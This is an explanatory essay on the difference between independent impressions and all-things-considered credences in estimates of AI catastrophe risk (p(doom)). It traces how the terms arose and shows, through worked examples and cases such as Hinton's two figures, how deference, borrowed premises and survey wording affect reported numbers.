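# Independent Impressions and All-Things-Considered Credences about AI Risk

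## What are the two numbers, and where does the distinction come from?

A person who estimates how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can give the number their own reasoning supports or the number they believe after taking other people's views into account. Writers on AI risk usually call the first an independent impression and the second an all-things-considered belief or credence.

The two numbers can be far apart, as in this invented example. Marta, a software engineer, has spent some months reading about AI risk. Based on the arguments as she understands them, she thinks there is a 40% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. She then talks to five people who have worked on the question for years, and all five say about 5%. They tell her nothing new about AI, but she thinks they are better judges than she is. When a friend asks her the next day how likely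 such a catastrophe is, she says 10%.

Marta's independent impression is 40%. This is the credence (her degree of belief, stated as a probability) that she would hold based on the evidence and arguments she knows, ignoring the mere fact that others believe what they do. Her all-things-considered credence is 10%, which also accounts for other people's opinions and how reliable those people are. She moved from 40% to 10% through deference, which means moving one's credence towards someone else's because they hold it. She deferred most of the way, and would have deferred completely if she had adopted 5%. Either way, she finds the arguments for danger as convincing as before, and has only learnt that five well-placed people find them less convincing than she does.

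In a 2021 note on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, researcher Michael Aird defined an independent impression as essentially what you would believe about something "if you weren't updating your beliefs in light of peer disagreement". It can draw on other people's reasons for their views, if you know them, but not on "the mere fact that they believe what they believe".

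An independent impression need not be one that a person formed alone. Suppose one of the five experts points out to Marta that two steps in her argument rest on the same assumption. She checks, agrees, and lowers her own estimate to 30%. That is now her independent impression. She isn't deferring to the expert, because she changed her estimate for a reason she understands. If the expert instead says only that he has thought about the question for ten years and that his estimate is 5%, only her all-things-considered credence should change.

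### What p(doom) is

Marta's friend would probably have asked for her "p(doom)", her stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose members have long argued over AI risk. It remained shorthand among them and some AI researchers until 2023. After OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the danger, and newspapers began using the term.

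People use "p(doom)" to refer to different events. Some mean extinction, while others include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. The period also varies, and some figures are conditional on somebody building very powerful AI. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover. Either number could be quoted as his p(doom). A survey of AI researchers that year asked about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next hundred years, and the median answer was 5% (the mean was 14.4%). That 5% and Christiano's 50% are estimates of different things, so they don't show a tenfold disagreement.

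This vagueness about the event adds to the vagueness about which number a speaker is giving. Even if two people agree on exactly what they mean by doom, their figures are not comparable if one has deferred to other people's views and the other has not.

### Odds, log-odds and likelihood ratios

Odds make it easier to see how much weight Marta gave the experts. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p). At 40% they are 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. At 10% they are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. To get from the first to the second she has to multiply by one sixth:

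2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9

That multiplier is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a credence on new evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the evidence is that five experienced people all say about 5%. By moving to 10%, Marta has in effect judged that this evidence is six times as likely if AI will not cause a catastrophe as if it will.

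A factor of six may or may not be justified. If these people would have noticed a real danger, their calm is evidence against one, and the factor could be larger. If they would have said 5% in either case, perhaps because alarm is bad for a career in their field, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and she should have stayed near 40%. She can't tell from the arithmetic which is true, but she can use it to work out what she has to believe about the experts for her 10% to make sense.

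Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the multiplication becomes addition. Marta starts at ln(2/3), about −0.41. The experts' opinion adds ln(1/6), about −1.79, and she ends at −2.20, which is ln(1/9), or 10% again. Independent pieces of evidence add up in this way. If she later met a second group, as reliable and as calm as the first, that had formed its opinion without any contact with the first, she could subtract another 1.79, which would bring her to a little under 2%. But if the second group had merely adopted the first group's opinion, she would have no new evidence about AI and should stay at 10%. The second group would give her the same figure in either case, so she cannot tell from the figure whether its opinion is independent.

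### Where the terms come from

The distinction came out of an argument about conformity on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. In April 2008 the cryptographer Hal Finney discussed Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a subject judged the lengths of lines among people whom the experimenter had told to give wrong answers. Finney (2008), in *Conformity Questions*, noted that a quarter of the subjects never went along with the group and that only 32% of the answers were wrong. He was dismayed that the subjects had conformed so little, whereas many people take Asch to have shown that humans conform too readily. He argued that when eight people contradict the evidence of your senses, they are usually right. In an earlier post, *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, he had chosen to treat the average opinion of humanity as a better guide on most issues than his own judgement.

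A commenter objected by citing an experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1969, in which participants filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two confederates who did nothing. When three real participants shared the room, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. Everyone had looked to the others for a sign of trouble, seen calm faces, and concluded that there was no emergency, so the majority opinion wasn't based on anyone's own observation of the smoke. Someone replied that the problem was people's failure to separate what they privately know from what they believe after absorbing the group's view. The reply suggested that better vocabulary might help, such as saying that one "pre-consensually" notices that the building seems to be on fire.

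That word did not catch on. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, a topic page with a history of the concept, another commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained of the "lack of generally-accepted terminology" for "the opinion of each person, before they factored in the opinions of the others". On the same day, Finney (2008) passed the complaint on to the blog's readers in *Naming beliefs* and invited suggestions. He added that beliefs of this kind are arguably more helpful to know, "for both majoritarians and others". Finney himself recommended following the majority, a policy that depends on such beliefs, because an average of human opinion is a good guide only if a fair number of the opinions in it come from people who looked at the question for themselves.

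Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and one of the blog's main contributors, proposed "independent impression", "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression". The economist Robin Hanson suggested "independent belief" and "first impression". Anna Salamon and a few others supported "independent impression", according to the EA Forum history, but the thread ended without agreement.

Salamon returned to the subject in March 2009, in a LessWrong post with Steve Rayhawk. They were looking for habits that would work for ideas as hand-washing does for germs, letting accurate beliefs spread while containing inaccurate ones, even when the people who hold them cannot tell which are which. They considered a rule of passing on only what one has personally checked, but thought it far too restrictive, since nobody can check more than a tiny share of what they believe. Nelson's distinction seemed to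 offer an alternative. People could keep sharing second-hand beliefs if they labelled them, separating "individual impressions", based only on evidence they had verified themselves, from "beliefs", which also include evidence from other people's impressions. Salamon and Rayhawk hoped this would prevent circular evidence, where a person's opinion spreads through a community and they later hear it from others and take it as confirmation.

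In a comment on *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, Hanson (2009) liked this proposal best of those in the post, but asked where the cutoff should fall, since evidence comes in many degrees of directness. If he has recently looked a fact up in an encyclopaedia, and someone else vaguely remembers doing so long ago, is the result an impression or a belief? This is a strong objection to Salamon and Rayhawk's wording, which, taken literally, would leave almost nobody with an impression about AI risk, because nearly everyone who thinks about the subject relies on experiments that other people ran. Under Aird's 2021 definition, Marta may use a published experiment she has never repeated, because the experiment is a reason and not somebody's verdict on the final question. She still has to trust whoever ran the experiment, so Hanson's worry remains, but it no longer rules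 out nearly everyone's impressions about AI risk.

For some years afterwards few people used the distinction. Kaj Sotala's 2012 LessWrong post on norms of epistemic hygiene repeated it, and according to the EA Forum history, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, revived it in 2017 by applying it in several posts. Her usage is close to the current one. An impression is how a question looks to you before you allow for anyone else's opinion. A belief is the position you would put money on, once you accept that you are not a much better judge than all the people who disagree with you. In her example, a friend's new project seems hopeless to you, but several people who do similar work are excited about it. Your impression is that the project will fail, but your belief may well be that it will succeed.

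Grace also asked whether people should keep track records of their impressions or their beliefs, and leaned towards impressions. A track record helps people learn how much weight each source deserves, and that is easier to learn from what a source thinks on its own than from what it says after taking everyone else's views into account. She suspected that people do the opposite by default. Anyone whose impression differs from their belief presumably thinks the impression is wrong, so they risk looking foolish by sharing it.

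In October of that year, Gregory Lewis independently drew the same distinction. His *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues at length that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any other equally reliable person, and it separates "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". In the comments, Claire Zabel pointed out that people she knew already said "impressions" and "beliefs", which she found less clunky. Lewis replied that he regretted not having seen those terms and that "impression" worked very well, but he doubted that outsiders would understand "belief" in the intended sense. His doubt was reasonable, since in ordinary English an impression is a kind of belief, and "all-things-considered" at least makes clear what the second number includes. Other people in the discussion called the first number their "inside view", using the phrase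 more loosely than psychologists do.

Aird didn't claim that the ideas in his 2021 note were original. He wrote it so he could link to it whenever he said which kind of opinion he was giving, and he used his own views as the example. His independent impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might plausibly be more likely than extinction. Few people who had thought hard about such risks seemed to agree, so his all-things-considered view was closer to their general view.

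### Comparing and averaging people's numbers

The distinction matters mainly when people compare their credences. Suppose Marta and a colleague agree on every argument about AI and share an independent impression of 40%. Marta tells a meeting 10% because she trusts the five experts, while the colleague says 40% because they place no trust in them. Their odds differ by a factor of six, but debating AI wouldn't resolve the difference, because they disagree only about the experts. Matching numbers can also mislead. Suppose a third person reaches 10% by their own reasoning. If the five experts announced that they had made a mistake, Marta would go back towards 40%, but the third person might not move at all.

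Averaging adds the further problem of double counting. Suppose a journalist polls Marta and her five experts and takes the mean. If Marta reports 10%, the mean is 5.8%. If she reports 40%, it is 10.8%. The 10% figure leaves out most of what she thinks for herself and counts the experts' judgement twice, once through their own answers and once through hers. For this reason Lewis, despite his modesty, held that the credence by one's own lights is usually more helpful to report in public, and that the modest one is mostly for private use. The journalist may well want to give Marta less weight than the experts, but that choice belongs to whoever does the averaging, and they cannot make it sensibly if she has already adjusted her answer towards the experts' without saying so.

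## What exactly counts as a person's own view?

The journalist who polls Marta and the five experts needs Marta's own estimate, so Marta has to decide which parts of her thinking are her own. People who write about AI risk often call this estimate their "inside view" and contrast it with an "outside view" that takes into account what others believe. Psychologists coined both phrases for something else, and using them this way makes it harder to tell when someone is deferring to others.

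### Inside and outside views

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use: the details of the case at hand, and the record of how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called a forecast from the details an inside view and a forecast from the record an outside view. Their 1993 paper describes a team Kahneman belonged to in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision making. When the members wrote down how long the work would take, every estimate fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the member who knew most about curriculum projects how similar teams had fared. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team finished its curriculum eight years after that conversation.

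A few minutes earlier, that colleague had given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's, although he already knew about the other teams. When he considered their record, he made a very different forecast without relying on anyone else's opinion. An outside view in the psychologists' sense can therefore be entirely a person's own.

The same is true of AI. Suppose Marta lists eight technologies that serious scientists once feared would kill much of humanity, and finds that none has. Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability by adding one imaginary case of each outcome. Zero catastrophes in eight cases becomes (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%. This forecast is crude because eight cases are few, she picked them herself, AI may be unlike all of them, and if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to list it. But she made the forecast without deferring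 to anyone, and it equals her all-things-considered credence only by coincidence.

A person can also adopt an inside view from someone else. Suppose Marta can recite, step by step, a story about how an AI system escapes human control, and believes it because she admires the researcher who told it to her. She is forecasting from the details of the case, but she is relying on the researcher's judgement rather than her own.

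By 2021 people had confused the two distinctions so often that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, advised dropping the phrases "inside view" and "outside view". He listed from memory the things he had heard people call an outside view, including forecasting from reference classes (sets of similar past cases), extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His list for "inside view" included detailed causal models, expertise in the subject, and intuitions from imagining a scenario closely. Deference was on both lists. People called it an outside view when they trusted a large group, such as the respondents to an expert survey, and an inside view when they trusted a few individuals. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive was also on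 both lists.

Kokotajlo mainly worried that calling a method "the outside view" gave it credibility it hadn't earned. Forecasting research supports using reference classes, but people who said "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" were sometimes claiming that support for just a feeling that AI risk is weird. He guessed, without counting, that about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

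A reviewer of the essay thought the advice was far too strong, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody proposes giving up those words. The reviewer would only have asked speakers to consider saying something more specific. Kokotajlo called that version very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept using the phrases for the difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. That difference is real, but it doesn't help the journalist, because Marta could have borrowed either a pattern or a mechanism from someone else.

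### Three numbers instead of two

Kokotajlo's suggested replacements included "my independent impression is" and "it seems to me". He meant the second for what a person would think if they neither deferred to others nor corrected for their own biases. So a person can have two different credences without deferring to anyone, depending on whether they correct for their biases.

A comment on Gregory Lewis's 2017 essay on modesty had already proposed a similar division. The commenter was familiar with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group in California. People there usually contrasted their "inside-view model" with their "belief", which also took into account flaws in the model, base rates and the opinions of peers. The commenter suggested separating out the opinions of peers, which leaves three things to report: the output of a model, one's own judgement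 after correcting for the model's likely errors and for base rates, and one's credence after deference.

Marta's numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that her argument for danger is a chain of steps, and that the probabilities of the steps multiply to 70%. She has built models at work and knows that they leave things out, so she thinks there is only an even chance that this one is roughly right. If it's wrong, she falls back on the 10% from her list of technologies. Her own judgement is then

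0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

Deferring to the five experts then lowers her estimate to 10%. If a friend asks for her inside view, she could say 70% or 40% without deferring to anyone. Her independent impression is 40%, since she used nobody else's opinion when she lowered her model's estimate.

The essay *What's this probability you're reporting?* argues that a probability "according to my model" may not refer to anything definite. Many models are deterministic and produce an outcome without a probability, so any uncertainty has to come from the person using the model. Other models include probabilities, but these usually describe randomness in the system, such as shocks to an economy, rather than the modeller's uncertainty. A person could average several models, but they would have to choose which ones to include and how to weight them. If they base those choices on their overall judgement,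 the average is hard to distinguish from an all-things-considered view.

A commenter on the essay suggested reading an inside-view probability as the probability of the event given that the model is correct. This gives Marta's 70% a clear meaning, since it is the 70% that went into her calculation. The reading works less well if her model is deterministic and her probability comes only from uncertainty about one of its inputs. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that this probability doesn't really come from the model, because it is just her overall credence about that input.

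The essay extends the complaint to numbers from a person's "initial inside view impression", where it is less convincing. Marta's 40% is an ordinary credence based on everything she knows except what other people have concluded. Bayesians routinely work with credences based on only part of a person's evidence. It is harder to say whether she can still work out what this credence is after hearing the experts.

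### Models and forecasts at the AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo now works with the forecaster Eli Lifland at the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The group forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones and reports its models' outputs separately from what its members believe, as in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

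In April 2025, two variants of its model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI system that beats the best human programmers at the work of an AI company. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was flawed or left out important factors, and some to other methods, which on the whole pointed to later dates. He added a year to get his median of 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

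By January 2026 the group had a new model, and Lifland adjusted its outputs in both directions, which he would not have done if he were only adding a margin for caution. For an AI that can take over an AI company's programming, his median was about a year and a half later than the model's. For AGI, which the group takes to mean AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, his median was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model made progress between those two milestones too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

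Several newspapers misreported these numbers in January 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, the errors were of three kinds:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had once been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. It had stressed its uncertainty from the start.
- Four papers compared the year that the group used to consider most likely with the date that the new model gave when every input was at its median. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median.
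- The same four papers (the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror) took the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the website was using Lifland's inputs at the time.

The comparison of a most likely year with a median does the most to exaggerate a change of mind. Someone who expects AGI soon, but thinks it might take many decades, can have a median years later than their most likely year without changing their mind at all. Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 that August and to December 2030 in January 2026. That is a shift of about two and a half years. The group accepted part of the blame, since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs. (It has since published another update, with its views as of April 2026.)

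Confusing the two men also matters, because Lifland's median for AGI was four years later than Kokotajlo's. Even "the model's forecast" partly reflected one person's judgement, because someone had to choose the inputs.

The group calls its members' own forecasts "all-things-considered" and defines them as including adjustments to the models' outputs. Lifland's stated reasons for his adjustments concern flaws in the model, so his forecast looks like the middle number of the three, his own judgement before deference. But his history of his views suggests that it also contains some deference. His median for AGI fell from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He says he has forgotten why, but that it was at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. They may have given him good arguments, or he may have drifted towards their opinion. The group publishes both Lifland's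 model and his forecast, so readers can compare the two, but they can't remove the deference from the forecast, and Lifland probably can't either.

### Borrowed premises and borrowed arguments

Hanson objected in 2009 that evidence comes in many degrees of directness. He was thinking of facts that people look up. The problem is worse for AI forecasts, because each rests on several premises and a person can take someone else's word for any of them.

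Suppose Omar thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will build AI far more capable than people this century, and a 50% chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe. He multiplies the two and gets 40%. The 50% is his own, but he took the 80% from a survey of AI researchers. If he had relied on his own reading of the field, he would have said 30%, and his result would have been 15%. His independent impression is 40% if it only has to exclude deference about the final question, since he never asked anyone how likely a catastrophe is, but 15% if it has to exclude deference about premises too. Even the 30% presumably depends on things Omar has heard from people he trusts, such as that today's methods will keep improving with more computing power, so there is no obvious point at which trust stops being deference.

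The best reply is that Omar doesn't have to find such a point. He can say that he took the 80% from a survey and supplied the 50% himself. This is more useful to the journalist than either total, because she may be polling ten people who all used the same survey. If the survey is wrong, all ten will be wrong too, so she'll want to know that they share a source before she treats their answers as ten separate judgements. Hanson's objection does show that the word "independent" is too strong. People who have not deferred to anyone can still make related errors. Two people who reason carefully from the same faulty experiment both have independent impressions, but they will probably go wrong in the same direction.

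A person's own view is harder to identify when she changes her mind because of an argument she can't fully evaluate. In the earlier example, an expert pointed out that two steps in Marta's reasoning shared an assumption, and she could check this for herself. Suppose he instead gives her a technical argument that current training methods are unlikely to produce AI with dangerous goals. She follows it line by line, finds nothing wrong, and lowers her credence from 40% to 25%. But she isn't an expert and wouldn't have spotted the flaw if the argument had been bad. She may have deferred to his judgment while believing that his argument had persuaded her.

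This must happen often, and an argument isn't part of someone's own view just because they can repeat it. But Marta can estimate how much she deferred by imagining that she had found the same argument in an anonymous document. If that would have moved her only to 35%, her impression is 35%, and the remaining drop to 25% is deference to the man who made the argument. She can also put the argument in her own words, ask him what she left out, and try to name an observation that would refute it, because the more trouble she has doing this, the more she is relying on him.

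Even someone who helped develop a field's arguments may be unsure why they persuade him. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028, and said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. He added that he was probably convinced only because recent events, such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), had already shaped his intuitions. If he was right, his colleagues' argument explains less of the change than he first suggested.

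### Opinions one has already heard

Other people can influence Marta's impression even if she gives their opinions no weight, because they decide which arguments she sees. If she reads mostly on a forum where nearly everyone is worried about AI, she may find twelve arguments for danger and two against. Where she reads an argument doesn't change how strong it is. But she shouldn't infer anything from the number of arguments for danger, or from never having seen a good rebuttal, because the forum's members would be less eager to share one. Her impression is still a definite number, but it rests on a slanted selection of evidence, and she can correct for the slant without adopting anyone's conclusion.

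She will struggle to say how large the correction should be. In 2021, when Lifland's median was 2060, he was applying a rule of thumb that people in AI safety lean towards early dates, or join the field because they already expect them. A year later he concluded that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median to 2050. By January 2026 it was 2035. This doesn't prove he was wrong about the bias, but he had little evidence for how much to correct for it. Kokotajlo complained more generally that people who make such corrections pick one bias, ignore any that might point in the opposite direction, and choose the size of the correction by intuition.

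It is also hard to ignore an opinion after hearing it. The EA Forum defines an independent impression by its history, as a belief "formed through a process that excludes epistemic deference". By that definition, Marta may permanently lose her independent impression once the experts' views have influenced her thinking. Aird's definition is hypothetical, so she can still say what her impression is, though perhaps not accurately. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Since even a number from a wheel swayed people's estimates, Marta is unlikely to be able to disregard one from five experts she respects.

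The surest remedy is to write down an estimate, and the reasons for it, before asking anyone else. Marta can also ask herself what she would believe if she learnt that all five experts had been joking. When estimates will be combined, even a rough separation of her view from theirs is much better than none. Suppose the experts' influence lingers and she answers 30%, when her true impression was 40%. She has still undone about three quarters of their influence, since they had moved her by 1.79 in log-odds and her answer reverses 1.35 of that. A journalist who averages her 30% with the experts' answers still counts the experts' judgement more than once, but far less than if she had said 10%.

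Philosophers who study disagreement have needed a similar separation. Under David Christensen's principle of independence, when I decide how much weight to give someone who disagrees with me about a claim, I shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind my own view of it. Otherwise I could dismiss anyone by pointing out that they had reached the wrong answer. To form an independent impression, Marta sets aside the experts' opinions and keeps her own reasoning, whereas to follow Christensen's principle she has to set aside her reasoning about AI and judge the experts on other grounds, such as their record or their incentives. Both tasks require her to divide up what she knows, which is hard to do with AI. She may trust an expert partly because he predicted rapid progress from larger models, and that same progress may be a step in her argument for danger. If she sets aside everything connected with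 her argument, she may have little left to judge him by. Anyone who accepts Christensen's principle therefore has to accept a rough division too, so roughness alone is a poor reason to give up on independent impressions.

Zach Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019) comes closer to the question that Marta faces. Barnett asks how philosophers can sincerely defend controversial views if their colleagues disagree so much that believing those views is irrational. He suggests that they defend the views they are inclined to hold when they set the disagreement aside, and he illustrates this with a team solving a logic problem. Each player works alone for a minute, then the players vote in turn, and the team submits the majority's answer. You have worked out one answer, but the first player to vote, who is usually more reliable than you, chooses the other. You now think she is probably right,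 yet the team may do better if you vote for your own answer. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and the other four players 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The team is then right about 86% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, compared with 80% if everyone copies her.

Barnett's players choose between only two answers, so they need only a rough sense of where their own reasoning leads. Marta has to give a number, which will be less exact. The players also get a minute alone before they hear any votes, whereas most people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have already heard many other people's estimates.

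## Which number do people give when asked for their p(doom)?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is one of the few people on record with both an independent impression and an all-things-considered credence. In June 2024 he took questions at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. About 38 minutes into the recording, he says of the existential threat from AI that "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He says he doesn't give that number in public "because there are other people who think it's less". He thinks a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" is 10 to 20%.

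The first number is clearly his independent impression. The second looks like an all-things-considered credence, but he didn't quite claim to believe it. He may have lowered his own estimate because people he respects disagree with him, as Marta did. Or he may still believe the risk is over 50%, as the word "actually" suggests, and offer 10 to 20% as a fair summary of what the people around him think. To tell, we would need to know which number he uses when he makes decisions.

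He could also have a practical reason to prefer the lower figure. A commenter in *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* recalls him telling METR that he wants to retire and does outreach rather than safety research. Someone trying to reach the public might choose a number that other scientists won't dismiss, even if it differs from their own estimate. This is a guess about his motives, and the reason he gave doesn't depend on it.

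People now quote each number without the other. One online encyclopaedia's table of well-known people's p(doom) figures includes both of Hinton's, labelled "all-things-considered" and "independent impression", but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes only "more than 50 percent". The page accurately introduces this as Hinton's personal estimate, but the quotation stops just before he explains why he doesn't usually give it.

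The news site Axios gave only Hinton's lower number in two articles in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a public argument about extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported his 10 to 20% along with his remark to CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed the same range next to figures from Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neither article mentioned that Hinton's range takes other people's opinions into account, so a reader would naturally assume that his own reasoning supports 10 to 20%.

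Accounts of Hinton's estimate differ in the event as well as the number. At METR, he spoke of an existential threat, which need not mean extinction. TechSpot reported him giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over", which he called a wild guess. Axios's second article gave the same range as his estimate of human extinction. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, an essay by someone far more worried than most, says Hinton believes there is over a 50% chance of AI killing everyone on the planet. A reader of the last two would think he had contradicted himself about extinction.

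### Other people who say which number they give

In 2026 an essayist on LessWrong criticized p(doom) as a vague and unhelpful meme but gave a figure anyway. The essayist always fails when trying to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives and all goes well, without assuming some mysterious breakthrough. In that sense their p(doom) is 100%, and they want anyone calculating an average to use that figure, though they don't actually believe it. Their sense of doom falls a lot once they allow for their own ignorance, but they give no second number because it would depend on what "doom" means.

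Like Marta's 70%, this 100% is the output of a model before any allowance for the model's flaws, so it is not an independent impression as Aird defined it. The essayist leaves out the figure that should be averaged, which is the one they reach after allowing for those flaws but before deferring to anyone. The 100% also has infinite log-odds, so if a journalist averaged people's log-odds, this one answer would make the group's average 100%.

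A commenter objected that the essay treated an outside view as just a summary of other people's opinions. The commenter bases their outside view partly on past cases, such as what happened when humans met Neanderthals, or when early governments trained standing armies that could have staged a coup. The essayist admitted being a bit sloppy about this, but still wanted people to separate the two kinds of view to avoid double counting.

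A commenter on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, also labeled their numbers carefully. They put about 25% on full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. In a footnote, they explained that they usually state probabilities "somewhat closer" to their view before deference, to avoid a cascade in which everyone defers to everyone else. After deference, their forecast would be a little more spread out, with a somewhat later median.

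This is a forecast of dates rather than a p(doom), and the commenter says the difference is small. Still, the forecast falls somewhere between the two numbers. The commenter found it hard to separate them fully because their views come from talking to a wide range of people. So even a speaker who knows the distinction well and tries to respect it may report a blend.

Some people borrow only part of their estimate. In early 2026 a forum user asked the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris how likely human extinction was in the next ten years. He put the chance of an AI takeover in that period at about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that extinction would be about 25% likely after a takeover. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9%, though this is only approximate because Greenblatt's 25% covers the three centuries after a takeover. The 35% appears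 to be Shlegeris's own, but the 25% is Greenblatt's, and "mostly agree" could mean either that Shlegeris had checked the reasoning or that he trusted Greenblatt. Like Omar, he showed which factor he had borrowed.

### Figures that come without a label

Hinton's is the only entry in the encyclopaedia's table with two labelled numbers. The table lists about forty people, and for some of the others its notes give the event, the period or a condition. Readers can rarely tell from them whether a person adjusted their number for other people's opinions, and at least one entry isn't a credence of either kind. The table gives 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but this is the range of credences he found reasonable in other people. He wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming that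 very powerful AI arrived soon.

The AI researcher Jan Leike has the same range in the table, for a different reason. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the interviewer first offered his own guess of more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike replied that this was probably the range he would give too. Because Leike was agreeing with a range he had just heard, a poll that included both men might count one opinion twice, though he may well have held that view for years.

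Sometimes a speaker explains enough of their reasoning to make a label less necessary. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, said in 2023 that he had arrived at about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI itself or the people using it would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Their product is more than 25%, so something else must have lowered the total. It could have been other people's optimism, or the thought that such an attack might fail. In the same interview, Bengio said he had spent weeks asking people for arguments that he shouldn't worry, and none had worked. Since he asked for arguments rather than estimates, his 20% is probably closer to an independent impression, though he didn't say so.

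*In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a clearer example, with a figure of around 80%. The remaining 20% is mostly the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, plus a small chance that the author is wrong about everything. The author doesn't attribute any of it to the fact that many researchers give much lower numbers. That disagreement might be included under "wrong about everything", but this makes up only a little of the 20%, so the 80% must be close to the author's independent impression.

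Most people who give a p(doom) don't explain it even this far, and they may have reasons to adjust the number that have nothing to do with evidence. One EA Forum user noticed that, in two conversations with people who might be put off by high probabilities, they had unintentionally given unusually low ones for the early arrival of transformative AI. The same person remembered feeling uneasy about an apparently anonymous survey in 2020 because they were giving 65% to things that they expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%, though they still gave the 65%. Adjusting a number to suit an audience isn't deference, because the speaker's credence hasn't changed, but a listener couldn't tell the difference, since both produce a figure that is closer to what other people think.

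If such shading were common, people should give higher numbers in anonymous surveys than under their own names. Another forum user checked this against published estimates and didn't find that pattern. Three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower figures than a fourth, so anonymity couldn't explain why the fourth was high. The comparison is weak because the surveys asked different questions of different people, but it counts against the idea that public numbers are generally much lower than private ones.

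Pressure can also lead people to give a higher number. *In partial defence of p(doom)* uses the question to judge people who work on AI at leading companies. It says that anyone who answers below 1% is "probably not familiar with the arguments" and may be "dumb in some ways". An employee who knows this and whose real estimate is below 1% has a reason to say 5%, just as a scientist whose real estimate is 50% has a reason to say 5% to sceptical colleagues.

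Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his show *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), thinks precision matters little. By his account, a large fraction of people, including more than a third of his guests, either get stuck on how probability works or give a figure such as 0.1%. He reads an answer between 10% and 90% as showing only that the guest takes the danger seriously, which he considers about one bit of useful information. Hinton's two numbers are equivalent for that purpose because both fall in that range. Whether a number is an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence matters more to someone who wants to compare Hinton's figure with Amodei's or combine them.

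### What the surveys ask

The main surveys don't tell people which number to give, although doing so could settle the matter. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, which produced the median of 5% mentioned earlier, drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its question specifies the outcome and, in one version, the period, but doesn't mention other people's opinions. Researchers can publish on AI without forming a view about extinction. Some may therefore have first worked out an estimate while filling in the survey, and others may have repeated one they had heard, but the results would present both as experts' probabilities.

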